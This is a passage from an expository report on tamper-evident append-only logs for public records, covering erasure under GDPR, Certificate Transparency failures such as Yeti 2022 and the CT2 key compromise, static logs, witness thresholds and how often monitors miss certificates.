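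An entry can also go missing before it reaches the tree, if the operator confirms receipt of a document but never adds it. No later head will reveal the loss, since no earlier head included the document. Certificate logs deal with this by giving the submitter a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time. Dowling and colleagues point out that cryptography cannot force the operator to keep that promise. But if the deadline passes and the operator signs a head for a list without the entry, the promise and the head together are evidence against the operator. Dowling and colleagues also prove that nobody can frame an honest operator in this way without forging its signature or finding a hash collision, which matters because people may falsely accuse an honest custodian of losing their documents.

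### Erasing a document but keeping its entry

An agency sometimes has to remove a document because a court orders it withdrawn or because someone named in it has a legal right to have it erased. If the agency removed the document's entry from the log, every reader who had kept an old head would see the same failed check that a forgery causes.

Custodians who may need to delete documents usually keep them in ordinary storage, outside the log. Each log entry holds only a document's hash, perhaps with a date and a reference number. Sigstore's Rekor, a public log for software developers, similarly records signed metadata about software. When a custodian deletes a document, its entry and all the hashes above it remain, so inclusion and consistency proofs still work. A reader can see that the agency registered something on a certain date and no longer offers it.

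A reader can tell from the log that a document is missing but not why, because a document that a judge ordered destroyed leaves the same kind of entry as one that an official wanted to hide. The custodian can add a later entry giving the date and legal ground of the erasure, and a sceptical reader can then ask the court whether it made the order. Without such an entry, the reader still knows which document to ask about.

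Crosby and Wallach propose a stricter method called safe deletion. The log labels each entry when it arrives, for example as one that the custodian must keep. A branch of the tree carries the "keep" label if anything beneath it does, and the hashes cover the labels as well as the entries. The custodian can later delete a branch that is not marked "keep", leaving only its top hash and label. An auditor can use these to check that the branch held nothing the custodian had to keep. In one test, they deleted everything from a log of four million messages except those from a single computer, which removed 98 percent of the messages and 95 percent of the tree.

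The method suits a retention schedule, such as deleting routine messages after five years. It works poorly for court orders, because the rule has to exist when the log starts and a judge may order the removal of a document that the log labelled "keep" ten years earlier. Once the custodian cuts off a branch, it can no longer produce proofs for heads signed while that branch was filling up, so auditors must finish any checks that use those heads before then.

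### Objections from data-protection law

If the document was about a person, deleting it may not be enough, because keeping its hash in a log for ever may break the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR gives people a right, in some circumstances, to have data about them corrected or erased, and it requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. The fullest official guidance is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board, whose members include the EU's national regulators. The guidelines are about blockchains, which are hash chains that many participants hold copies of. Parts of them do not apply to a ledger with a single operator, but the reasoning about hashes does.

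The EDPB treats a hash of personal data as personal data. It considers a plain hash too weak, in general, to protect such data on a public blockchain, because anyone who can guess the original text can hash the guess and compare the two hashes. A short form with a name and a date of birth leaves few possibilities to try. The EDPB also will not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to erase personal data. It warns that if the designers of a blockchain made no provision for deletion, the only remedy may be to delete the whole chain.

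The EDPB prefers techniques that add a secret. The custodian can hash the document together with a salt, a long random string stored outside the log. If it later deletes both the document and the salt, nobody should be able to connect the remaining hash with the document, provided that the salt never leaked and the hash function remains secure. A cryptographic commitment, which also combines the document with a random secret, can give stronger protection. In the strongest schemes, the value left in the log would fit any document equally well once the secret is gone. The EDPB presents salted hashes as a way to reduce the risk, but elsewhere advises against recording personal data on a blockchain in hashed form. It does not extend that advice to commitments, though it wants all these techniques tested and combined with other safeguards.

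Whichever technique the custodian chooses, a reader needs the salt or secret to check a public record against the log, so the custodian has to publish it with the record. Anyone who kept both can still match the record to its log entry after the custodian has deleted its own copies. Erasure therefore works best for records that few people could check.

Whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data may depend on who reads it. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB follows the EU Court of Justice's ruling in EDPS v SRB and accepts that the same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. On that view, the hash could be anonymous for a reader who has neither the document nor the salt. But when an organisation releases information for anyone to use, the EDPB says the test should generally consider everyone who will have access.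 Its example is a press release, which the court assessed from the position of investigative journalists, who are better than most people at identifying someone. Those journalists can also read a public log, and some of them may have kept a copy of the document.

The point remains unsettled. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a law firm's commentary, criticises the Board for not explaining when hashing counts as effective anonymisation after that ruling. The Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation may answer this, but they were open for comment until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

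The conflict does not arise for records that name nobody, so an agency can safely log the hash of a table of unemployment rates, for example. Land registers and court files do name people, but the law may favour permanence for some of them. The EDPB allows personal data to stay on a public blockchain for as long as the chain exists if the purpose justifies it and the custodian has assessed and addressed the risks. It mentions property registers as a case in which legislators might require a blockchain and restrict people's rights accordingly. Where no such justification applies, it recommends considering whether the custodian needs such a strong guarantee of integrity.

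A custodian that uses salts must also protect them. If an intruder or an AI agent deletes the salts, the log stays intact and every consistency proof still succeeds, but only someone with their own copy of a salt can match a document to its entry. Backups guard against this, but they also give the custodian more copies to find and destroy when a lawful request for erasure arrives.

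## What certificate logs show about failure

The largest public append-only logs hold website certificates, which let a browser tell a bank's real site from an impostor's. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) reports that many of these logs have more than two billion entries each. Outsiders have checked them and publicly debated their faults for about a decade, so they provide unusually good evidence of how append-only logs fail.

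### Why browsers demand a receipt

In 2011 an intruder compromised DigiNotar, one of the certificate authorities that issue certificates, and it started issuing malicious ones. According to Wikipedia's *Certificate Transparency*, work on public logs began after that incident, and Google engineers submitted a draft standard in 2012. They were trying to keep false certificates from going unnoticed. At the time, as McPherrin (2025) explains in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, an authority could issue a false certificate that an attacker used against a small number of people, and nobody else might ever hear of it.

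In Certificate Transparency, the system that Google's team designed, an authority submits each certificate to several logs before issuing it. Anyone else may submit certificates too, but each log accepts only those that trace back to an authority it recognises, so that people can't fill it with junk. The log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate by a deadline, usually 24 hours in the original design. The authority normally puts these timestamps inside the certificate, so every visitor's browser gets them.

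In 2018, Chrome began refusing new certificates without receipts, and Apple's software did the same a few months later. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* now requires receipts from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer one. The logs must belong to at least two operators, and at least one log must still be in good standing when the browser checks. Chrome rejects certificates that don't meet these requirements. For years, this was the main pressure on authorities to log certificates, because issuing an unlogged one did not itself break Chrome's rules. According to DigiCert, a large authority that also runs logs, Chrome's rules have required authorities to log all public certificates since June 15, 2026.

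Certificate logs have exposed misconduct, and *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) credits them with the removal of several untrustworthy authorities from browsers' trusted lists. But a browser checks only that a certificate has receipts. Whoever reads the log must judge whether the certificate should exist, and some improper certificates have gone unnoticed.

### Twenty-three failures in ten years

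Ayer's company, SSLMate, watches the logs on behalf of website owners. In a later talk, *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025. Sixteen were fatal, meaning the log never returned to normal service.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal to the log |
|---|---|---|
| The log issued a receipt but never added the certificate | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
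| The log was down for several days | 5 | 3 |
| The operator signed inconsistent tree heads | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry did not match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| An intruder may have taken the signing key | 1 | 1 |

A dishonest operator could have produced the same evidence in eleven of these cases: the six broken promises, the four sets of inconsistent heads and the one mismatched entry. But the causes Ayer found were mostly mundane. Six failures happened because logs issued receipts before adding the certificates. When submissions arrived faster than a log could process them, it added certificates after the deadline or never added them. The cause of four more failures is unknown, but Ayer suspects it was the same.

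Another six failures came from keeping the log in a database. In 2017 a botched database recovery led an operator to sign inconsistent heads. In 2023 a recovery took weeks and affected three logs. Two more failures were configuration mistakes. One operator reused a log's signing key for a test log, and another connected a test log to a real log's storage. Of the remaining five, two were random hardware errors, which Ayer lists as cosmic rays. The other three were an error in manual administration, an operator with too few resources, and a break-in.

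Ayer estimates that three changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures: issuing receipts only after storing a signed tree head that covers the certificate, keeping log data in plain files, and running software that catches configuration mistakes. The upper figure includes every failure attributed to the causes these changes address, including four whose causes he could only guess. None of the changes would have stopped the hardware errors or the break-in.

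### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

On June 30, 2021, Ayer's monitoring program hashed the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert, and got a different top hash from the one DigiCert had signed for a log of that size. Google's Chrome team and someone else running an open-source version of Ayer's program also saw problems.

Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, whose certificate hash was not in the tree. DigiCert reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before the company signed the tree head, so Ayer flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn and found one of the results in the tree. The first byte should have been 10110111 but was 10110110.

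In a message to the mailing list where browser makers and log operators discuss such incidents, Ayer attributed this to a hardware error, perhaps caused by a cosmic ray. Only one bit changed, which is good evidence for that explanation. Editing the certificate would have changed about half of the hash's 256 bits, as adding a full stop to the sentence about the fox did.

DigiCert could not repair the log. It would have needed another certificate that produced the wrong hash recorded in the tree, and finding one would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. It could have corrected the tree instead only by signing a second, different head for a size it had already signed, which monitors treat as a sign of tampering. Without a repair, every later tree would contain the bad hash, so the log's certificates could never again match its signed heads. The operator of another log, Nimbus 2018, had been able to fix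 a mismatch by changing the entries it was handing out to match the signed head.

Consistency proofs would still have succeeded, because the wrong hash stayed in place from one head to the next. Ayer's program found the error by downloading the certificates and hashing them again. Archivists make the same kind of check when they rehash stored files.

People browsing the web were unaffected because any certificate with a receipt from Yeti 2022 also had one from at least one other log. When a log fails, browsers classify it as "retired". Its old receipts still count towards the number a certificate needs, but the certificate must also have a receipt from a log in good standing. Ayer noted that seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022, also without affecting web users. A certificate would stop working only if every log that had issued it a receipt failed before the certificate expired.

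### What an intruder could do with a log's key

A year earlier, DigiCert had retired another log, CT2, because of a break-in. Rowley (2020), writing for DigiCert in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, announced on May 3, 2020 that an intruder had compromised the log's signing key the evening before, through a recently disclosed flaw in the software that managed its servers. Later that day, Rowley wrote more cautiously that the intruder had been running other programs on the machines and did not seem to realise that the key was accessible. But DigiCert had no proof that the intruder had left the key alone, so it assumed the key was compromised.

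A thief with a log's key can sign receipts for certificates the log has never received, and can sign tree heads for an invented list. The key does not let the thief change copies that monitors have already downloaded, or fake a consistency proof between an old head and an altered history, which would require a hash collision. The thief also cannot use it to make certificates, because that requires a certificate authority's key. DigiCert kept its own authority key on separate systems.

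The receipt rule guards against most of the remaining danger. Someone with both a false certificate and CT2's key could have forged a CT2 receipt, but Chrome also required a receipt from another log, and getting that one honestly would have made the certificate public. Existing certificates kept working, but DigiCert (2020) advised authorities to replace any CT2 receipt issued after 5 p.m. on May 2, the time of the last tree head it was sure of.

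Chrome, however, chose a cut-off more than a day later, when the log stopped accepting submissions. A participant on the mailing list asked why Chrome would accept receipts from a period when the intruder might have had the key. O'Brien (2020) replied in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that an earlier date would have broken legitimate certificates without making anyone safer. This is right, because whoever has the key can put any date on a forged receipt, so the protection came from the other log.

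O'Brien also explained that Chrome cannot tell whether a log misbehaved by accident or on purpose, so it treats nearly every incident as deliberate. It can be this strict because losing one log does little harm. However, rejecting CT2 outright, so that its receipts no longer counted, would have made millions of certificates fail.

### Files instead of databases

In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda proposed a simpler log design, and log operators have been moving to it since 2025. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains why Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013, gave up its old logs. Each held 7 to 10 terabytes in a database, and one test log had failed when its database reached its limit of about 16 terabytes. Users who tried to download a whole log overloaded it. The logs cost nearly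 a million dollars a year.

In the new design, usually called static, a log is a collection of ordinary files known as tiles. Each tile holds up to 256 certificates or 256 hashes from one level of the Merkle tree. Full tiles never need to change, so an operator can put them on any web server, and other people can copy and share them. Ayer points out that a log has no use for a database's update and delete commands. An operator can still overwrite a file, and readers need the hashes to detect that. The static design makes tampering easier to detect because the whole log is much easier to download and check.

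The other change is to the receipt. Valsorda's software, Sunlight, returns a receipt only after it has added the certificate to the log, and the receipt includes the certificate's position. If the log is overloaded, the submitter has to wait, but the log does not issue a receipt for a certificate it might fail to add. The standard is a little looser. DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, acknowledges that other software could assign a position and publish the entry slightly later, so Chrome allows a delay of up to one minute. Apple sets the same limit for static logs but still allows the older kind 24 hours.

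Static logs are also cheap. Valsorda runs one on a single server for about $10,000 a year, according to McPherrin. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that the part of this log for certificates expiring in the second half of 2025 ended its service with 100 percent uptime, as measured by Google. But in *Static CT Logs* (Suvorov, 2026), a discussion from March, a Cloudflare engineer says that Chrome had rejected the company's static logs, which run on its own software, for the time being because of intermittent outages that were still unexplained.

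By 2026, adoption of static logs was broad but uneven. Chrome at first required each certificate to also have a receipt from an old-style log, but has since dropped that rule. Let's Encrypt, which issues most of the web's certificates, stopped adding to its old-style logs in December 2025 and has preferred static ones since March 27, 2026. But in April, Valsorda (*Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, 2026) found that the other large authorities still mostly used old-style logs run by Google, DigiCert, Sectigo and Cloudflare. Google's authority expected to start using static logs in the second half of the year, and Apple still required one old-style receipt per certificate. An SSLMate list from about autumn 2025, which includes test logs, had 84 logs running the main program for the old design and 57 running one of the three main static programs.

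The change also left monitors that read only the old format unable to see certificates in static logs. At least one monitor, MerkleMap, refuses to cover logs that run Sunlight, and its *Static Certificate Transparency* cites a security dispute with Sunlight's developers. Anyone who relied on MerkleMap alone would have an incomplete view of the certificates that authorities had issued.

Google plans to remove the receipt. Its *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a system in which an authority signs one tree head for a batch of perhaps millions of certificates, and each website sends browsers a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. An authority could not issue a certificate without logging it, because this proof would make up most of the certificate. Google is testing the system in Chrome with Cloudflare and plans the first public certificates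 of this kind for early 2027.

### What carries over to public records

Only one of the 23 failures involved an intruder, who apparently did not know what they could access. The record therefore shows how often honest operators fail, which is more often than the mathematics of Merkle trees might suggest, but it is weak evidence about a determined adversary. Ayer could count only failures that somebody had noticed, and an attacker who controlled a log would try to avoid showing altered data to a program like his. Monitors did catch one wrong bit among 65 million entries, so they would probably soon catch clumsy tampering in data they can see.

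Ristić raises a different worry about deliberate attacks. An authority that cannot get enough receipts cannot issue usable certificates, and in 2025 five organisations ran the logs that held most certificates. An agency that refused to publish anything without a receipt would have the same weakness. An attacker might stop it from publishing new records even if they could not alter its old ones unnoticed.

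Public archives also have no equivalent of the browser. Chrome automatically rejects an unlogged certificate, even if the user has never heard of a log. A spreadsheet program will open a table of unemployment figures whether or not the table has a receipt. If the CDC had kept a perfect log in early 2025, its relabelled datasets would still have opened normally, and nobody would have discovered the change until someone asked for a proof. An archive could copy Google's newer idea and build an inclusion proof into the official version of each document, but some program or institution would still have to reject documents without one. A court could do this for electronic exhibits, or a journal for the datasets behind its articles.

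Whoever rejects records would need a rule for what to do when the check itself fails. Chrome stops enforcing the receipt requirement if it has gone 70 days without an updated list of approved logs, so an old browser can still open websites. The case for allowing access is even stronger for public records, since someone who needs to read a law should not have to wait for a log to be repaired. But an attacker could then turn off enforcement by keeping the check from working for long enough.

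Public records also last much longer than certificates. By March 2029, no new certificate will be valid for more than 47 days, so a failed log will soon stop mattering, but a record such as the unemployment rate for January 1990 never expires. If an agency's only log suffered the same fault as Yeti 2022, the agency could enter all its records in a new log, but that would prove only that the records had not changed since they were entered there. Registering every record from the start in two logs run by different operators would avoid this problem. A log that can handle the web's certificates costs roughly $10,000 a year, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

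If an agency kept a second log, it could also retire a faulty one as Chrome does, without first settling whether anyone was to blame. Otherwise, it would have to persuade its readers that the fault was accidental. DigiCert could do so because an edit is very unlikely to flip only a single bit. There was no such evidence for the six logs that issued a receipt for a certificate but never added it, since a certificate that the operator lost can't be distinguished from one that it suppressed.

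## Witnesses and monitors outside the log

Four certificate logs failed because their operators signed contradictory tree heads, apparently by mistake. A dishonest operator could do this on purpose and show each reader only one of the two histories. Every proof the readers asked for would be valid, so catching the operator takes people outside the log. Some compare what different readers see, and others judge whether the entries should be there.

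### Two readers with different histories

Suppose the statistical agency's log holds four monthly figures. The agency shows Ana a version in which the second figure is 4.2, and shows Ben a version in which it is 4.1. Ana asks for an inclusion proof and gets a valid one, because her version does contain 4.2 and the agency signed its tree head. Ben gets a valid proof for 4.1 for the same reason. A month later the agency adds a fifth figure to both versions. Both readers ask for a consistency proof from their old head to their new one, and both proofs succeed because the first four figures in each version haven't changed.

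Neither reader can detect this split view alone, however many proofs they request. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues point out in *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) that an operator can always deceive readers who talk only to it, by keeping a separate log for each reader and running each log honestly.

Showing people different versions of a log is most useful to a dishonest operator when those who would object see the harmless version. *Gyokuro* (2026), a design for private database lookups, gives the example of a certificate log whose operator shows browsers a copy containing a malicious certificate and shows monitors a copy without it. A land registry could do the same by showing a bank a forged transfer and the owner the original title.

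If Ana and Ben compare their heads, they will find that the agency signed two different top hashes for the same log size. *tlog checkpoint*, an open specification for tree heads, forbids an operator to sign both, so the signatures are evidence against the agency. The agency also has to keep the two versions separate for as long as the log runs, because no later head can extend both. If it ever sends Ana a head meant for Ben, her next consistency proof will fail.

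### Why readers rarely compare tree heads

Engineers call this exchange of tree heads gossip. The designers of Certificate Transparency expected all browsers to do it but left the method to a later document, according to Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023). Several proposals followed. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) would have had browsers and websites pass heads to each other during ordinary visits. Even a country-wide firewall would probably not hide a split view for long, since one traveller's laptop could carry the evidence abroad. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), a draft standard with three ways to share heads and receipts, expired in July 2018. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) would have had routers collect tree heads as they passed through the network.

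Two years later, Meiklejohn and colleagues quoted a description of gossip as having "next to no deployment in the wild". They say this is because the proposals required changes to internet infrastructure, communication among many parties, or a blockchain. Educated Guesswork adds that browsers have no obvious way to find each other. The 2015 proposal also depended on website owners, who update their servers slowly and by hand. Privacy was another obstacle, because a browser that reports a suspicious certificate also reveals which site its user visited.

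Chrome has a partial substitute for users with default settings. For a small share of their connections, it asks Google, without revealing the exact certificate, whether Google has a record of the receipt. If Google should have a record but doesn't, Chrome uploads the certificate. Educated Guesswork objects that this makes Google the guarantor, and that an attacker who controls a victim's network could block the report.

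Gossip also fails for a reader who is cut off from everyone else. In Sigsum's *Follow up from weekly meet*, a June 2026 message, the log researcher Rasmus Dahlberg gives the example of the San Bernardino iPhone, for which the FBI wanted Apple to write special software in 2016. A phone in an evidence room cannot compare the log it receives with the log others receive.

In *Fortress*, Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026) propose a form of gossip in which users of a messaging service compare heads through their contact lists. Their messages pass through the same server they are trying to check, so the server could alter them. Signatures would prevent that if users had each other's real keys, but people lose their phones and need new keys, and the server delivers those too. Under the proposal, a user with a new phone meets one contact in person, and the other contacts accept the new key only after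 a majority of the user's contacts confirm it. Kucherenko and colleagues prove that either everyone sees the same data or someone obtains public proof of misconduct. But they assume that all users are always online, and they say the protocol is not ready for use.

Gossip may work better for public records than for the web. A national statistics log might have a few dozen serious readers, such as libraries, newspapers and universities, that are already in contact with each other. Two librarians could compare a 64-character hash by telephone. This would detect a split view between their libraries, but not one aimed at a single citizen.

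### What a witness checks

A witness does the comparing on behalf of readers. In the protocol that Meiklejohn and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

1. The operator sends the witness a new tree head.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and replies with the latest head it has stored.
3. The operator sends a consistency proof from the stored head to the new one.
4. If the proof succeeds, the witness stores the new head and will sign it. If it fails, the witness refuses and can pass both heads to an investigator.

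Suppose a witness has signed Ana's head, and the agency then asks it to sign Ben's. The agency cannot produce the proof, so the witness does not sign. If Ben accepts only heads that the witness has signed, he rejects the false history immediately, whereas gossip would reveal it only after he had relied on it. The signatures can also accompany the record, so they protect even the phone in the evidence room.

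Developers of Sigsum (2022), a free system for running witnessed logs, explained on their mailing list that a single witness's signature means only that nobody has shown that witness a split view. A witness's first signature means even less, because the witness had no earlier head to compare. Since one signature proves little about what other people have seen, readers need signatures from several witnesses. According to *tlog cosignature*, the specification for these signatures, readers can check that enough witnesses have signed a head before trusting an inclusion proof.

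Witnessing takes little computation or storage. Under the companion specification, *tlog witness*, a witness has to store only the latest head of each log. In tests by Meiklejohn and colleagues on a log of 67 million entries, a witness took about 6 microseconds to check that 30 new entries extended the old log, and about 90 microseconds to sign the result. Each stored head took up 112 bytes.

### Witness networks in 2026

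Few witnesses offer a service that a public archive could rely on. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the first policy the Sigsum project recommends for real use. The policy lists two logs, run by Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad VPN, and three witnesses, run by those two companies and a third, Tillitis. The file-encryption program age already uses this policy for its releases.

Other operators are still preparing their witnesses for production. In spring 2026, Google's TrustFabric team, which also develops log software, had a development witness and a staging witness (a rehearsal for real service), and was working on a production one. IPng Networks, a log operator, says on its *Certificate Transparency* page that it runs a testing witness and a staging witness, and has no launch date for its production witness. It has tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs and promises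 to support it on a best-effort basis until December 2029. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another staging service, whose operators warn that it is likely to encounter bugs.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, which is older than the other accounts, reports the largest count, 15 ArmoredWitness devices. Volunteers can plug in these small devices at home or at work.

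| Operator | Witnesses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN, Tillitis | 3 | In Sigsum's production policy |
| Google | 2 | Development and staging |
| IPng Networks | 2 | Testing and staging |
| Geomys | 1 | Staging |
| ArmoredWitness volunteers | 15 | Running, all with Google's software |

Sigsum never changes a policy after releasing it, so that a proof that passed once will always pass. This suits records that people will check decades later, but an old policy will also go on accepting a witness that someone has since compromised. If the log is still running, a careful reader could switch to a newer policy and ask the log for a fresh proof, because a head signed by today's witnesses also covers the old entry.

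### Requiring five signatures out of seven

Suppose every reader uses the same seven witnesses and accepts a tree head only if at least five of them have signed it. To maintain a split view, the agency needs five signatures on Ana's head and five on Ben's. That makes ten signatures from seven witnesses, so at least three witnesses must sign both. An honest witness never signs two conflicting heads, so all three must be compromised.

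Three compromised witnesses are also enough. The agency shows Ana's version to two of the four honest witnesses and Ben's to the other two, so with the three compromised witnesses signing both, each version gets five signatures. With only two compromised witnesses, the attack fails. The most even split of the five honest witnesses is three and two, which leaves one version with four signatures, one too few.

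The attack is harder if the agency has already shown the true history to everyone. Honest witnesses will then refuse to sign a conflicting version, so the agency needs five compromised witnesses to change last year's figures, compared with three to start a split with today's entry.

Outages matter as well. If three witnesses are offline, only four can sign, and readers will reject every new head until one returns. The general rules for *k* signatures out of *n* witnesses are 2*k* − *n* compromised witnesses for a split view (or none, if that number is negative), *k* for rewriting a history that all the honest witnesses have signed, and *n* − *k* + 1 outages to stop new heads. For seven witnesses, they give:

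| Signatures required | Compromised witnesses for a split view | Compromised witnesses to rewrite a settled history | Outages that stop new heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

A reader who requires only three signatures has no protection against a split view even if all seven witnesses are honest, because the agency can show one version to three of them and a different version to another three. Requiring all seven gives the most security, but then one broken machine stops publication. A formula by Meiklejohn and colleagues for tolerating two dishonest witnesses gives a threshold of five of seven. One of Sigsum's test policies requires two of three, which a single compromised witness could defeat. According to a comment in that policy, the threshold was chosen for reliability.

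An outage affects new publications but not records whose proofs readers already hold. A participant on the Sigsum (2025) mailing list explained that checking an old proof requires no contact with the log or its witnesses. If each of the seven witnesses were offline a tenth of the time, at random, new heads would stall 2.6 percent of the time. For a monthly statistic, waiting an hour would usually solve the problem. But compromised witnesses can also refuse to sign, and if two do, the other five must all be online to avoid a stall.

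### Witnesses that fail together

These numbers hold only if witnesses fail separately. Sigsum's design document states the assumption that no more than a threshold of *independent* witnesses stop following the protocol. The networks of 2026 do not yet satisfy it well. Rudberg acknowledges that the three companies in Sigsum's production policy have the same parent, and two of them also run the policy's logs. If one of those two wanted to split its own log, it would already control one of the three witnesses.

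Different people hold the 15 ArmoredWitness devices, and pressuring all of them at once would be hard. But a participant on the Sigsum (2025) list noted that Google's team chooses those people and controls the software updates. Transparency.dev therefore treats the network as a single "reputational unit". A reader who counted the devices as 15 independent witnesses would still be relying on one team.

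Shared software is a less visible link between witnesses. The ArmoredWitness builds on OmniWitness, which IPng's witnesses also run, so two unrelated operators could have the same flaw. Sharing a machine also creates a risk. Geomys runs its staging witness on the same machine as its production logs, so an intruder there could reach both a log and one of the witnesses meant to check it.

If a reader requires signatures from five of seven witnesses, no single flaw, cloud host or administrator should be able to affect more than two of them. If three witnesses run the same program, one serious flaw in it could give an attacker the three signing keys needed for a split view, and one faulty update could take all three offline. An AI system that is good at finding flaws makes such an attack more likely, as it does for archives that share software. It also makes it easier to find a separate flaw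 in each of three different programs. Different software therefore still helps, but separate keys, hosts and administrators matter more than they did before such systems.

Some uniformity among witnesses can be justified. Anyone can inspect the ArmoredWitness's hardware and software, and a public log records its updates, so a malicious update would leave evidence. Fifteen volunteers who each wrote their own program would probably make more mistakes. A mix of a few well-examined programs would be better, and it is possible because any witness that follows the open specifications can sign for any log.

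### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

A witness will sign a log that contains false records, as long as the operator only adds entries at the end and shows everyone the same log. So someone also has to read the entries. In Certificate Transparency, monitors do this by searching the logs for certificates that website owners did not request.

In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare learned that it had missed twelve such certificates for 1.1.1.1, the numerical address of one of its best-known services. The service translates website names into the addresses that computers use. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued the certificates without permission between February 18, 2024, and August 2025. Fina put them in public logs. The first public report came on September 1,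 2025, 561 days after the first certificate was issued.

Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address. It revoked five of them within 33 minutes, but the other seven stayed valid for periods ranging from nine days to more than three months. On the morning of November 6, 2024, it revoked three within five minutes, then issued six more over the next ten months. So Fina's staff handled these certificates repeatedly without fixing the cause.

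Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice because it runs certificate logs and a monitor that warns its customers about unauthorised certificates. By its own account, the monitor did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare also said it had too many certificates to review by hand, lacked adequate filters, and had not switched on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy. When two outsiders reported the problem through its official channel on September 2 and 3, staff misjudged both reports. The company began investigating only after someone wrote to a public mailing list, 54 hours after the first public report.

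Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate its service, though it could not check Fina's statement that it had destroyed the secret keys. An attacker would also have needed to intercept traffic from users whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's did, but Chrome, Apple, Android and Firefox did not. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky, because most programs that use this kind of service accept certificates that are not in any log. These certificates were in the logs only because Fina had added them voluntarily.

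*Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed three certificates for 1.1.1.1 that were still valid on September 3. Other participants in that discussion looked for more, and by the next evening they had added a suspicious certificate for 2.2.2.2, which is assigned to Oracle, and several with malformed names or private network addresses. Dahlberg cites the case as evidence that a working monitor is harder to set up than the designers of such systems assume.

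### How much monitors miss

Most website owners rely on third-party monitors, since reading every log means processing millions of entries a day. Sun, Lin and colleagues tested six of these monitors in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*. For 52 days in early 2020, they asked each one for all the current certificates of about 4,000 websites, combined the answers into a reference list of 964,050 certificates, and checked what each monitor had left out.

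Every service missed some certificates. crt.sh did best, failing to return 8.4 percent of them at least once, and Facebook's service did worst, at 65.7 percent. These figures include certificates that the services returned later. crt.sh and SSLMate eventually returned everything on the list, while Entrust's service never returned more than half of it. Delays ranged from about two days for Google and SSLMate to more than a month for Entrust.

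Many of the gaps had mundane causes. Most of the certificates missing from Facebook's service were lost when results ran to several pages. Entrust returned no more than 5,000 results per search. Most of SSLMate's omissions came from errors it reported to the user, which is much better than a silent gap because the user knows to try again. Sun and colleagues identified 14 possible flaws or limitations, and warned that an attacker could design a certificate that a particular service would fail to show the domain's owner.

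The figures are old, and some of the services have changed or closed. Facebook fixed its paging error after the researchers reported it, but it also limited results to 10,000, and a search for microsoft.com then returned only expired certificates. The reference list would also have left out any certificate that all six services missed, so the true miss rates could be higher. The researchers propose "watchers" that continuously compare monitors with each other, as the study did.

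Monitors can also make errors that hide a log's mistake. In October 2024, Let's Encrypt gave a new log an end date in the wrong year. Ayer misread the year when he set up his monitor, and noticed only when it warned him about certificates outside the range he had entered. He reported the log's error in a mailing-list discussion with McPherrin (2024).

Public records are harder to monitor because fewer people know what the right entry would be. Cloudflare knows which certificates it ordered, and a landowner knows whether they have sold their house, but nobody outside the statistical agencies can tell from the log whether an unemployment rate of 4.1 percent should have been 4.2. A monitor could still report that the agency had replaced a figure, registered two versions of the same table or skipped a month, and leave it to a specialist to ask why.

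### Who can act on an alarm

Cloudflare could not revoke the certificates it found, so at 12:16 UTC on September 3, eight minutes after declaring an incident, it notified Fina, Microsoft and a European trust service provider. Microsoft reported that evening that it was blocking the certificates, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. After 18 months of inattention, the response took less than a day because Microsoft decides which certificates its software trusts and did not need Fina's agreement.

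A witness that receives conflicting heads from a log can refuse to sign and raise an alarm, but it cannot close the log. Browser makers can stop accepting the log's receipts, as Chrome did with earlier failures. Mozilla recognises the logs on Chrome's list, according to *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025), so Chrome's decisions also affect Firefox users. The list can also cause damage if other people misuse it. *When log list users go bad* (DeBlasio, 2025) describes how a misconfigured software library made Android apps from banks, UPS and McDonald's crash on opening, which affected tens of millions of users.

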